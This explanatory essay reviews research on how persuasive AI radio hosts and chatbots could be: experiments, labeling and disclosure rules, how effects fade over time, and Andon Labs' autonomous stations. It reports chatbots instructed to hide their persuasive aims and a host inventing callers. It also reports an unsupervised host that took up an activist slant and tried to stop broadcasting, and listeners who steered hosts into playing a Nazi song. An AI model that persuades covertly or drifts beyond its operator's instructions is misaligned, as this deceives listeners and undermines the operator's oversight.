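In the last of the debater experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 professional canvassers to compete with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at raising money for Save the Children. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and the AI by 21p. The AI persuaded slightly more people to donate (by 6 percentage points), but the bigger difference was in how much donors gave.

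The canvassers had to type, and might have done better in person. But the result suggests that the AI's advantage extends beyond what people say in surveys. It also shows that facts can encourage action when they are about that action. The researchers had told Claude to explain what individual donations achieve, not just why the cause matters.

### Objections to the laboratory setting

These results may not hold outside an experiment. All the participants were volunteers on paid survey platforms, so the AI had their attention from the start. A reviewer of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* noted that people who agree to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to its arguments than most voters.

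Participants in the *Levers* experiments could leave with their full fee after two exchanges, but they stayed for seven on average, so many of them seem to have found the conversation interesting. In the debater experiments, the AI had a clear lead in 45 of the 49 subgroups that the researchers examined, including groups defined by age and politics. But every subgroup consisted of volunteers, so this result cannot show how people who would refuse such a conversation might respond.

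Hackenburg and colleagues accept that 14 minutes of sustained attention is hard to get without paying for it. They also argue that differences in how many people see a message tend to matter more than differences in how persuasive it is. An AI host's audience would have chosen to be there, which is an advantage over a chatbot that contacts strangers. But many listeners would be driving or cooking, and few would follow an argument as closely as someone who has to type a reply.

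The choice of topics also made persuasion easier. The debaters picked policies they expected to argue well. The first *Levers* experiment used issues with moderate public support so that opinions had room to move in either direction. The much smaller effects in the Trump–Harris experiment are probably a better guide to how far an AI host could shift its listeners' firmest political views, at least in a single conversation.

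Participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The petitions and donations are evidence against this, because they required people to hand over personal details or money. So is the follow-up survey, which still detected a small part of the AI's effect on attitudes after several months, since people seem unlikely to keep up a polite pretence for that long. However, the donations came out of a £1 bonus that people had only just received, and signing a petition takes a minute, so neither is much evidence of whether an AI could change how someone votes or persuade them to set up a monthly donation.

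None of these experiments let an opponent reply. Someone who heard the AI's case for a toll did not then hear another AI or a person point out its mistakes. Real campaigns are full of competing messages, as Vargiu and Nai emphasise. The Trump–Harris experiment came closest to these conditions, because it took place while both campaigns were advertising heavily, and it produced some of the smallest effects. Party loyalty may explain those small effects just as well, so it is unclear how much of the AI's influence would last after a good rebuttal.

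The human competitors also could not paste in prepared text or start typing before their partner had replied, though a real campaign worker could do both. More importantly for media hosts, they were strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the AI may not outperform persuaders whom an audience already knows and trusts, so the experiments do not show that a new AI host would be more persuasive than a popular human presenter.

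## What changes when the AI speaks to an audience

When an AI host broadcasts, every listener hears the same words, and the host cannot tell when a listener disagrees. The evidence suggests AI would keep roughly two-thirds of its persuasive effect under these conditions, at least with people who pay attention. But it would probably lose most of its lead over human persuaders, because a human presenter with a good script can give listeners facts as quickly as an AI can speak them.

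### Conversations and fixed messages

In two of the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked some participants to read a 200-word persuasive message that an AI had written, instead of talking to it. Conversations were more persuasive than the messages by 2.9 percentage points (41%) with GPT-4o and by 3.6 points (52%) with the larger GPT-4.5. The messages must therefore have moved people by about 7 points, around two-thirds as much as a conversation.

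The comparison is somewhat unfair to the written message, which would take about 80 seconds to read aloud, while the average conversation lasted nine minutes. People who talked to the AI therefore received more arguments as well as replies to their objections, and the experiments do not show how much each contributed. A nine-minute talk might be nearly as persuasive as a nine-minute conversation, or people might stop paying attention if they can only listen.

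In tests with AI, Argyle and colleagues did not find a back-and-forth exchange much more persuasive than a single generic message, although the elaboration likelihood model suggests conversation should work better. According to the model, people change their minds more durably when they have to think hard about a subject, for example by asking questions or defending their views (PsyPost, *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion*, 2026). *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) also found no clear difference between one-off messages and conversations in how AI compared with human persuaders (p = 0.53). It covered only eight results from one-off messages and four from conversations, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

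A broadcast cannot reply to a listener's own objection. If someone thinks a road toll would be unfair to carers who drive between patients, a chatbot can answer that point as soon as they type it, but a presenter has to guess what listeners will object to. Answering the most common objections in advance might recover much of the loss, since personalisation added very little in the *Levers* experiments. However, even the AIs that knew nothing about the user in those experiments could respond to what people typed, so the value of a direct reply is still uncertain.

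A host could also put callers on air and answer them while everyone else listens. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reports a roughly comparable experiment. Participants discussed eating habits with an AI persuader in the presence of a second AI agent, which the persuader either convinced or failed to convince. After an icebreaker conversation, participants changed their attitudes more when the second agent was convinced. But a convinced agent was not significantly better than no second agent, while an unconvinced one made the persuader less effective. An unconvinced caller might therefore weaken a host's case more than a convinced caller would strengthen it. A host that selected its callers, or invented them with synthetic voices, could keep unconvinced ones off air.

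### Articles, voices and video

AI's advantage over humans is much smaller in fixed texts than in typed conversation. Researchers quoted in Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* found that AI messages on a range of policies were about as persuasive as messages by people when readers did not know the source. *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025) found that people trusted fake news articles by AI and by humans equally overall, but trusted the AI articles more when they argued against vaccines.

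In an early test, AI speech was less persuasive than human speech. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes an experiment with more than 3,800 people in American states without a close Senate race. Audio clips in the AI's voice changed opinions 78% as much as clips by humans, and spoken conversations with the AI changed them 65% as much as conversations with a person. A week later, both AI effects were close to zero. OpenAI rated the model's persuasion risk as low for voice and marginally medium for text.

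That model is now old. A later version of GPT-4o was more persuasive in text, and synthetic speech has presumably improved too, so the test is poor evidence that a current AI voice would be less persuasive than a human one. It does suggest that an AI's large lead in typed conversation may not carry over to speech.

AI-generated podcasts are closer to what a host would produce. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From SERPs to Sound*, used Google's NotebookLM to make podcasts about six propositions, such as "obesity is a disease" and "abortion should be legal". Each podcast supported its proposition, opposed it or covered both sides. The 483 American participants heard one podcast and read one page of search results with the same slant, in either order.

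Among people who heard the podcast first, the supportive version raised agreement by 0.64 points more than the balanced version on a seven-point scale, or about 11 points on a 100-point scale. The opposing version lowered agreement by 0.44 points, which could be due to chance. Slanted search results had no detectable effect on people who read them first.

A podcast can apparently shift attitudes about as much as a conversation, but this estimate is very imprecise. Each group had only about 80 people, and the supportive podcast's effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 1.25 points. Participants also earned bonuses for answering questions about the content, so they had an unusual reason to concentrate. Even then, about 41% finished with the same attitude they had at the start.

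Wang and colleagues also report that people who heard the podcast first changed their attitudes more overall. This is weak evidence that podcasts are especially persuasive, because in their statistical model the difference comes mainly from attitudes people held before they heard or read anything.

Seeing a speaker on video seems to add little persuasive power. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, tested 72 clips on 7,609 Americans. For each clip, participants watched the video, read a transcript that also described the pictures, or saw nothing. The transcripts moved attitudes by 0.07 standard deviations for political advertisements and 0.14 for clips about COVID-19, and video added a further 0.08 and 0.11 respectively.

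Video therefore roughly doubled the effect of the transcripts, but that effect was very small. Wittenberg and colleagues note that persuasive writing does not normally take the form of a transcript, so a good article might have closed part of the gap. Video made a larger difference (0.26 to 0.28 SD) to whether people believed the events in the clip had really happened. Video might thus help a realistic AI presenter only a little when it argues against a toll, but more when it shows fabricated footage of a minister admitting the toll was a mistake.

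### How many facts fit into a broadcast

The AI in the debater experiments made far more factual claims than its human opponents, and this seems to explain most of its lead. Hackenburg and colleagues report that it sent about 6.5 replies averaging 294 words each, which comes to roughly 1,900 words. A presenter speaking at 150 words a minute could read them aloud in just under 13 minutes.

The table gives the same calculation for the other persuaders. Word totals are the average message length multiplied by the average number of replies, so they are approximate.

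| Persuader | Words per conversation | Factual claims | Words per claim | Minutes to read aloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,910 | 37 | 52 | 12.7 |
| AI slowed to human speed and length | 350 | 12 | 29 | 2.3 |
| Coached elite debaters | 280 | 4.6 | 60 | 1.8 |

At full speed, the AI mostly wrote more sentences than the debaters, rather than packing many more facts into each one. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute and could have spoken more than four times as fast. On air, the AI would have to slow down to that speaking pace.

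A 13-minute broadcast can therefore carry as many claims as the AI's conversations did, and a human can present it just as well. A radio presenter with a researcher and a script does not have to compose anything live, as the debaters did, so the AI's lead of 4 to 8 points over people typing live gives little reason to expect a similar lead over a well-prepared human host. This is an inference, because the debater experiments did not compare scripted broadcasts.

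An AI writer might still have some advantage in brevity. The slowed-down AI made a claim every 29 words, and a 13-minute script at that rate would contain about 65 claims. But listeners cannot reread a sentence or pause to think, so many of the extra claims might not register. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many claims as the debaters but only matched them in persuasiveness, which suggests that adding facts does not always help.

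An AI host's speed would mainly help its operator run more channels for longer, and would do less to persuade each listener. A station that talked around the clock would need 216,000 words a day, far more than one human writer could produce. An AI could write all of them and update the script whenever the news changed. But someone who listens for an hour hears about 9,000 words whether the host is an AI or a human.

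The host would regain its advantage when it answered listeners by text, because it could again send long replies almost instantly. On a phone call, it would still be limited to the speed of speech. An operator who wanted to persuade people might therefore use the broadcast to attract an audience and make the detailed arguments in private messages.

### What people say about AI presenters

Many people say they would rather not get their news or entertainment from an AI. *Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News* (2024) cites a 2023 Swiss survey in which 84% of respondents preferred news made without AI. Only 29% said they would read news produced entirely by AI, while 55% said they would read news produced with AI's help. The article also cites research in which audiences preferred human journalists even when they rated the AI's work as equally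 credible, so quality alone does not explain the reluctance.

Radio listeners seem to feel similarly. Coats (2026) reports in the trade magazine *Radio Ink* that in a survey of 1,500 people, country music listeners preferred playlists chosen by humans to AI-generated ones by nearly six to one. But that survey was about who picks the songs, and listeners might care more or less about who speaks between them.

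For 13 hours on 27 April 2023, the Swiss public station Couleur 3 used clones of its presenters' voices to read AI-written scripts. The station did not tell listeners about the AI until noon, although the voices already sounded slightly strange. The station's head, Antoine Multone, describes the day in the Reuters Institute's *The day AI clones took over a Swiss radio station*.

Some listeners asked for the humans back, while many others were impressed. Multone says the main feedback was that people wanted a human companion who made them laugh. He thought the cloned voices were amazing but the jokes were not funny. Staff read every script before broadcast to keep false news off the air, so the clones were not autonomous hosts. The audience also knew from noon onwards that it was an experiment. It lasted one day, which is too short to show whether listeners would have switched to another station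 or got used to the clones.

### When the audience knows it is an AI

Most experiments suggest that people's dislike of AI presenters does not make those presenters less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. One group saw the message labeled as the work of an expert AI, another saw it labeled as the work of a human policy expert, and a third saw no label.

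The messages moved people by 9.7 points on average. Labeling them as AI-written made no significant difference to that shift compared with labeling them as human-written or not labeling them, even though nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it. Without a label, only 31% of readers thought an AI had written the message, so the label gave most people new information. Older participants were an exception and moved about 3 points less with the AI label than with the human one. An AI host might therefore be slightly less persuasive on a station with an older audience.

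Labels also seem to have little effect on persuasion in conversation. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested this with 1,500 British adults, who talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot moved people by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label shown before and during the chat. The experiment was large enough to rule out a label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

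This result is less surprising than the one for written messages, because 98–99% of participants in every group realised they were talking to an AI. Almost 30% of those shown no label remembered seeing one. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested 2,610 people and found that a basic AI label did not change their perceptions of a flattering chatbot. Stronger warnings made the chatbot seem less objective but had limited effect on how far people accepted its advice.

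Not every study agrees. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they carried an AI label. In another, people thought an AI adviser was less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. The studies probably disagree partly because some asked how persuasive an argument seemed, while others measured whether readers' opinions changed. Gallegos and colleagues cite evidence that people's ratings of political messages don't reliably predict the messages' effects.

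Knowing that the speaker is an AI may sometimes make people easier to persuade. Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek found that people were more open to hearing opposing political views from an AI than from a human, according to the Stanford GSB article.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and a colleague in which participants debated questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some participants thought their partner was an AI and others thought it was a person, but an AI wrote all the replies. People argued back less when they believed they were talking to an AI, and changed their minds more as a result. Many of them thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

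This effect would probably be weaker on air. A listener cannot change a human presenter's mind by arguing with the radio either, so she has little reason to hold back more with an AI than with a human. The effect may matter more when the host talks to listeners privately. When to exercise is also a low-stakes question, and people might defend their views on abortion or immigration just as hard against an AI as against a human.

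### How distrust can shrink an audience

The surveys and the label experiments are compatible because they cover different stages of persuasion. In the surveys, people report whether they would choose AI content, while the experiments measure how far opinions move among people who have already agreed to read or chat.

Suppose a human host in a city of 100,000 adults has 10,000 listeners and shifts each listener's opinion on the road toll by 4 points. This moves the city's average opinion by 0.4 points. The station then announces that it has replaced the host with an AI that reads the same scripts. If 7,000 listeners leave and the other 3,000 still shift by 4 points, the city's average moves by only 0.12 points. The host's total influence is 70% lower because fewer people are listening, although its arguments are no less convincing to those who stay.

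The label experiments could not have detected this loss. Participants in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, for example, had to exchange at least two rounds of messages before they could move on, whereas a real listener can change station at the first mention of AI. But people often say they dislike something and use it anyway, so the surveys may exaggerate how many would leave. The listeners who stayed would be those who minded AI least, and they might be easier or harder to persuade than those who left.

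### What hosts have to disclose

Australia and the European Union both require some AI systems to identify themselves. Australia's radio code covers regular programmes and news broadcasts with a synthetic voice. In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must ensure users know they are dealing with an AI. This duty would cover a host that chats with its listeners. Gallegos and colleagues add that the Act requires labels on some AI-generated or manipulated content.

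These duties let people avoid AI hosts, but would probably do little to protect those who keep listening. Telling people what the AI is meant to achieve seems to work better. In the British experiment, another group saw the same AI label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to conceal that aim. The chatbot's effect fell to 6.3 points, about half its effect with the label alone. These participants argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind it.

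A similar announcement on air might be "the owner of this station has instructed the host to oppose the toll". It would presumably make the most difference for a host that seemed neutral, since listeners already know what an openly partisan presenter wants. But regular listeners might stop noticing it after a few weeks.

EU law requires political advertisements to be labelled as such and to show who sponsored them, but this law does not cover AI chatbots. Extending the idea to AI hosts would raise two problems. An operator might lie about the instructions it gave the host, so *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* argues that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit. An autonomous host might also develop a slant that nobody asked for, which even an accurate copy of its instructions would not reveal.

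## Whether daily exposure adds up or fades

An AI host can return to the same subject every day, but most experiments on AI persuasion measure the effect of a single conversation or message. The evidence suggests that most of the effect of any one exposure fades within days or months, so daily repetition probably sustains an effect more than it increases it. If each programme had a lasting effect, even a weak host could change its listeners' views a great deal within a year. Nobody has run the long experiment needed to test directly whether the effects of daily exposure add up.

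### How quickly a conversation wears off

In the longest follow-up so far, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 participants rate the same policies again in September 2026, a median of ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the true remaining effect could easily be zero.

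The effect on donations did not last either. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus and could again give some of it to Save the Children. The researchers detected no remaining effect of the AI or the canvassers.

Studies with shorter follow-ups found that more of the effect remained. In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) still found shifts in moral judgements after 14 to 16 days, though only 47 people completed that follow-up. Thomas Costello and colleagues had an AI argue against conspiracy theories that participants believed. This reduced belief by 22%, and the reduction persisted at a two-month follow-up, as Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025)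 recount in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*. Evidence against a specific factual claim may have a longer-lasting effect than an argument for a policy.

Velez and colleagues show what happens in between in the most detail. Before their experiment on basic income, they ran a pilot in which participants had to discuss social media with the chatbot. They instructed the chatbot to argue to some participants that social media is good for mental health and to give others a balanced account. They removed these instructions after about a week and kept surveying the same participants.

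| Time since the first survey | Effect on attitudes (SD) | Share of the first effect |
|---|---|---|
| First survey, instructions still active | 0.173 | 100% |
| 3 weeks | 0.101 | 58% |
| 5 weeks | 0.062 | 36% |
| 6 weeks | 0.067 | 39% |
| 7 weeks | 0.083 | 48% |
| 8 weeks | 0.060 | 35% |
| About 9 weeks | 0.027 | 16% |

Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.04, so the apparent recovery in the seventh week is probably noise, and the last figure could be zero. The belief that changed most lastingly was about scientists' views. After eight weeks, people who had heard the favourable case for social media still agreed about 0.1 SD less that scientists consider it harmful. They never became detectably less supportive of banning it for under-16s.

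### How quickly advertising wears off

The effects of political advertisements fade even faster. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) worked with Texas governor Rick Perry's 2006 re-election campaign to randomise about $2 million of advertising. They varied when television advertisements began in 18 media markets and how often they ran, and polled voters every day.

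Perry's standing improved by 4.73 percentage points in the weeks when the television advertisements aired, according to *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials. In the following week, their effect on opinion was −0.17 points, which is practically nothing. Radio advertisements had no significant effect, which is a poor sign for audio persuasion, but a short advertisement is very different from an hour with a familiar host.

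Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, linked about 12,000 interviews from the 2000 presidential campaign to the advertisements running in each person's area. They estimated that an advertisement's effect fell by half in about four days. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, this took one or two days.

Short-lived opinions can still decide how people vote. County results from 2000 suggest that advertisements shown the day before the election had about 28 times as much effect per viewing as those from the previous six weeks. Hill and colleagues conclude that votes in state and congressional races can be "rented" but "not bought". Their example is Meg Whitman, who spent $140 million on her 2010 campaign for governor of California, against her opponent's $25 million. Her summer advertising kept her ahead until mid-September, but she fell behind once her opponent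 began to spend, and she lost the election.

Hill, Zaller and their colleagues explain the fading in a way similar to Zaller's model. They say most people answer with whatever comes to mind, so an advertisement stops influencing them once they forget it. They say a minority update a running judgement as they listen and keep it after forgetting the details. They also cite an experiment by Mitchell (2012), who gave participants one new fact about a candidate's positions each week. The latest fact dominated participants' evaluations and overrode the earlier ones.

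Longer arguments may have more lasting effects. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) found that reading a single opinion article shifted policy attitudes by about 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, or 8 points out of 100, and that the shift lasted at least a month. An AI host's extended case against a road toll would probably work more like an article than an advertisement, if people listened closely.

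### What a regular dose would add up to

Suppose that a host devotes one long programme a month to attacking the toll. On its own, each programme would move listeners by E points, and a share r of any effect survives each month. Right after programme number n, the total is:

total = E × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

As n grows, rⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total levels off at E / (1 − r). From then on, each programme only replaces the effect that has faded since the previous one.

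If the effect decayed exponentially, losing the same proportion every month, the ten-month follow-up gives a value for r. The share left after ten months was 1.9 / 12.9 = 0.147. The tenth root of this is about 0.83, so listeners would keep 83% of the effect each month, and its half-life would be about 3.6 months. The effect of a monthly programme would then level off at about 5.7 times the effect of a single programme. Across the confidence interval for the follow-up, this multiplier ranges from 3.4 to 7.8. But if the effect halves every four days, as it did for presidential advertisements, almost none of it survives a month and the multiplier is about 1.

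Two measurements are not enough to tell which curve is right. The exponential curve implies that 83% of the effect remains after one month, but the *Levers* follow-up found only about 40%. Hill and colleagues had the same problem with much richer data. Their estimate of the half-life in the presidential campaign ranged from two to eleven days, depending on the curve they fitted. The next table applies four possible curves to monthly programmes. All but the last fit the ten-month result.

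| How the effect fades | Multiplier after 12 programmes | Eventual multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| By the same proportion every month | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| To 40% in the first month, then slowly to 15% by the tenth | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| To 15% in the first month, and then not at all | 2.6 | No limit |
| Completely within a week | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The third row would worry a regulator most in the long run, because every programme would leave a small permanent effect, and these effects would keep adding up. After ten years the multiplier would be 18.5. Detecting such an effect would take several measurements spread over a year or more.

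All these calculations also assume that the tenth programme is as persuasive as the first, which cannot be true if the effects are large. If one programme had the full 12.9-point effect of an AI conversation, a multiplier of 5.7 would give a shift of 74 points. That would move listeners who began at 40 out of 100 to 114, which is above the maximum score.

It is more realistic to assume a limit, L, on how far the host could ever move its listeners. If each programme closes the same share of the remaining distance to that limit, the total levels off at:

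E / (1 − r × (1 − E/L))

With a limit of 20 points and the same slow decay, listeners would end up about 18 points from where they started, only 1.4 times the effect of the first programme. The 20-point limit is invented, but any plausible limit greatly reduces the multiplier when a single programme is already very persuasive, and matters much less when each programme has a tiny effect.

A daily show makes the result even more sensitive to the rate of decay. If each episode moved listeners by half a point and the effect had a four-day half-life, the total would level off at about 3 points, and more than 90% of that would disappear within two weeks of the host going off air. With a half-life of 3.6 months, the total would level off at about 80 points. Studies of human personalities have found nothing close to that. Following mostly political creators for five months, for example, moved people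 by only about 0.1 SD. So daily effects must be much smaller than half a point, fade much faster than the ten-month follow-up suggests, or not add up in this simple way.

### Why repetition might work

The best-documented benefit of repetition is the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to rate a statement as truer when they have encountered it before. In one of the earliest experiments, Hasher and colleagues asked people to judge true and false statements, then tested them again two and four weeks later with a mix of old and new ones. Participants rated the repeated statements as more valid whether or not they were true, according to *That's just like, your opinion, man*, an article on whether the effect extends to opinions.

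*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After a correction for signs of publication bias, repeated statements were rated truer than new ones by an average of 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement seems truer than about 64% of new ones. Among studies that waited more than a week before testing people, the difference was 0.25 standard deviations.

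Some of the conditions that strengthen the effect resemble ordinary listening. The effect was 0.47 when people took in the statements passively, but only 0.10 when they had to judge, on first hearing each one, whether it was true. Someone who hears while cooking that the toll would cost commuters £600 a year is unlikely to stop and assess the figure. The effect was also no weaker when the repeated statement was reworded but kept its meaning, so an AI host could make the same claim in many different ways without sounding repetitive.

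But the effect was only 0.17 for news headlines, perhaps because people read them more warily than trivia. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) found that repeating advertising claims did not make them seem truer when people concentrated on accuracy. Ye and colleagues found that the effect reversed, to −0.18, when people were given some sign during the first exposure that a statement was false. Corrections and information about unreliable sources seemed to work better than simple labels, although few studies tested each.

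Most of the gain also comes early. EBSCO's encyclopedia entry *Illusory truth effect* describes a 2020 study that repeated statements up to 27 times. Perceived truth rose most at the second encounter, and later repetitions added only a little. A host that quoted the same £600 figure every day for a year would therefore gain much less than 365 times the benefit of quoting it once. Even listeners who come to believe the figure may still support the toll.

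New arguments might extend the effect, since a listener who didn't mind the cost of a toll might care about the traffic it diverts past a school. An AI host could keep producing new arguments for longer than most human presenters. But in the debater experiments, tripling the number of claims in a conversation added much less persuasion than the first dozen claims had, so the fiftieth new argument against a toll would probably be less persuasive than the fifth.

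Repetition could also work through other people. Udry and Barber (2024) report in *The illusory truth effect* that repeating headlines makes people more willing to share them, as well as more likely to believe them. If enough listeners repeated the host's view at work, opposing the toll might come to seem normal, and colleagues would reinforce that view even on days when nobody listened to the show. Hill and colleagues likewise suggest that a constant flow of messages may hold mainstream political norms in place. Making a view seem normal in this way would require many listeners in the same community, which most new hosts would not have.

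### Why it might stop working

People seem to become less willing to change their minds as a conversation goes on. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) tracked the positions of people and AI models through long conversations and found that both changed their stance less often over time, and mostly kept their positions from the 21st turn on. A break of a day or a week might make people more open again, so this is only weak evidence about the effect of a daily show.

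The audience also changes. A host cannot convert listeners who have already come to oppose the toll, and those who dislike the host's politics are the most likely to leave. After a year, the host may be speaking mainly to people who already agree, and can then do little more than reinforce their views.

Boredom limits how many episodes people hear. In the four-week experiment by Kirk and colleagues, the warm AI's lead in engagement shrank as the novelty faded. Participants also felt less understood over time, by an average of 1.7 points a week. The warm AI's advantage in helpfulness started close to zero and did not change. A host that relies on charm may therefore lose its appeal sooner than one that gives people useful traffic reports.

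### Studies that lasted for weeks

The eight-week experiment on basic income by Velez and colleagues is the closest anyone has come to testing whether an AI's persuasive effect builds up over time. In seven weekly surveys, the covert chatbot's effect stayed between −0.020 and 0.023 SD, with no clear sign of growth. The researchers also used earlier chats to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings to persuade them. The top third averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78, but the top third were no more persuaded.

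Timing seemed to matter more than quantity. The effect was 0.099 SD among people whose chats had included an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, 0.059 among those with an opening in the previous week, and 0.034 among everyone. Rapid fading would produce this pattern, but what people chose to talk about determined who was in the first two groups, so those groups may have differed in other ways.

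These results are only weak evidence against an AI host's persuasive power. Participants heard very little persuasion, and the chatbot was meant to go unnoticed. A host could openly discuss the toll for 20 minutes every morning.

Other long studies leave the question open because they measured something else or had no suitable comparison group. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides data on 770 Italian adults who discussed one topic, such as climate change, with the same AI once a week for four weeks and reported after each session how far their opinion had changed. Everyone talked to an AI, so the data cannot show how opinions would have moved without one. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed 992 people who asked an AI for advice over five days, and found that personalised models changed how people sought advice and shared information. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control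 Study of Companion Chatbot Use* tested how three weeks of using Replika affected people's social lives.

Regular use might also make people easier to mislead. Rani and colleagues had 67 people judge whether news items were real, with an AI arguing for the correct answer. The AI improved their accuracy by 21% while they were using it, but after four weeks their accuracy on new items without its help had fallen by 15.3%. If relying on AI caused this decline, long-term listeners might become worse at spotting a host's errors. But the sample was small, and participants may have been getting tired of the task.

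### The trial that would settle it

A decisive trial would run for at least six months and randomly assign several thousand people to one of three versions of an AI host's daily programme, all with the same voice, music and local news. In one, the host would argue against the toll several times a week. In another, it would make the full case once, in the first week. In the third, it would never mention the toll. Participants could stop listening, and the analysis would include those who did, because losing listeners is part of a host's total effect.

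A separate survey would measure attitudes every month. The gap between the first and third groups should keep widening after the early weeks if the effects of repeated arguments add up, but soon level off if repetition only renews a fading effect. Halfway through, the host would stop mentioning the toll to a random half of the first group, and the surveys would continue for a year to track how the effect fades. The researchers could also vary whether the host offered new arguments or repeated old ones, and run the same test on a subject on which people already had firm views.

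Such a trial would be expensive but feasible. With 2,566 people in their final survey, Velez and colleagues could reliably detect an effect of about 0.05 SD, or 1.7 points out of 100. They had planned a second survey four weeks later to measure how long the effects lasted, but cancelled it because the covert chatbot's effect was so small.

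## AI hosts and AI political campaigns observed in use

AI hosts are already on air and AI campaigns are texting voters, but hardly anyone has measured whether they change what people believe. Most of the evidence is about how many people they reach. The most autonomous hosts have had tiny audiences, and very few of the voters contacted by political chatbots reply. The AI personalities with large audiences are mostly entertainers or belong to a platform people already used.

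### Andon FM

The fullest public record of autonomous hosts comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems by letting them run real businesses, including a shop, a café and several vending machines. It later gave four models an internet radio station each. The stations had been broadcasting for about half a year by May 2026, according to *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (Andon Labs, 2026). By then, Claude Opus 4.7 was running Thinking Frequencies, GPT-5.5 was running OpenAIR, Gemini 3.1 Pro was running Backlink Broadcast and Grok 4.3 was running Grok and Roll Radio.

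Andon gave each agent $20 and the same prompt, "Develop your own radio personality and turn a profit", and added that as far as they knew, they would broadcast forever. The agents could search the web, buy songs, plan programmes, answer the phone, reply to posts on X and check their audience figures. In the published part of the prompt, Andon did not ask them for political opinions.

The Gemini station shows how a host with endless airtime and no editor can run out of material. In its first days it was arguably the best of the four, with relaxed introductions to songs such as "Here Comes the Sun". About four days after launch, it began recounting the worst disasters in history and pairing them with pop songs. It followed an account of the 1970 Bhola cyclone, which killed an estimated 500,000 people, with "Timber" by Pitbull and Ke$ha. The model's written reasoning shows it chose the song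 for a lyric about something going down.

Andon switched the station to another model, Gemini 3 Flash, on 17 December, and the host's on-air commentary filled up with corporate jargon. The host first used the catchphrase "Stay in the manifest" on 6 January. It was repeating the phrase 80 times a day by 10 January and 229 times a day by 14 January, or about once every six minutes. By February nearly all its commentary followed one template and ended with the same sign-off.

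A meaningless catchphrase is unlikely to change anyone's beliefs. But if the host had kept repeating a false figure for a road toll instead, someone who listened for 20 minutes would have heard it about three times, and repetition tends to make statements seem truer. The effect would be limited because few people would keep listening to a station like this.

The Claude station turned to activism after one news story, although its operator had not asked for a political slant. Shimabukuro recounts that it kept returning to ethical and political questions and at one point tried to stop broadcasting. This suggests that the causes an autonomous host takes up can depend on which story it finds, so even its owner may not be able to predict them. Andon ran only one Claude station, so nobody knows whether a second would have reacted to the story the same way.

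GPT's host was comparatively restrained. Grok's repeatedly fell into loops and later deteriorated so badly that Andon paused the station. Chance, rather than the characters of the four models, could account for a lot of the variation, because there was only one station per model and at least one change of model along the way, though The Decoder describes four entirely different personalities emerging from the same setup.

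### Callers who took over the hosts

Almost nobody listened to the stations for months. Andon launched them publicly on 14 May 2026, and thousands of people then tuned in, some to see what they could make the hosts do. One person paid Grok's station a dollar, and according to Shimabukuro's account of Andon's July update, the host treated them as a major sponsor and mentioned them 131 times. Listeners also persuaded Gemini's host to change languages and, once, to play a Nazi marching song, for which it then apologised.

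In these cases the audience influenced the host. A caller might fool a human presenter too, but a producer would probably step in well before the 131st mention. A propagandist could exploit the same weakness, since persuading a host that already has an audience might cost a dollar, while building an audience is slow and expensive.

This also makes it harder to tell whose views an autonomous host is spreading. A listener who heard the marching song could reasonably have blamed Andon, Google or the model, even though the idea came from another listener.

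### How many people listened

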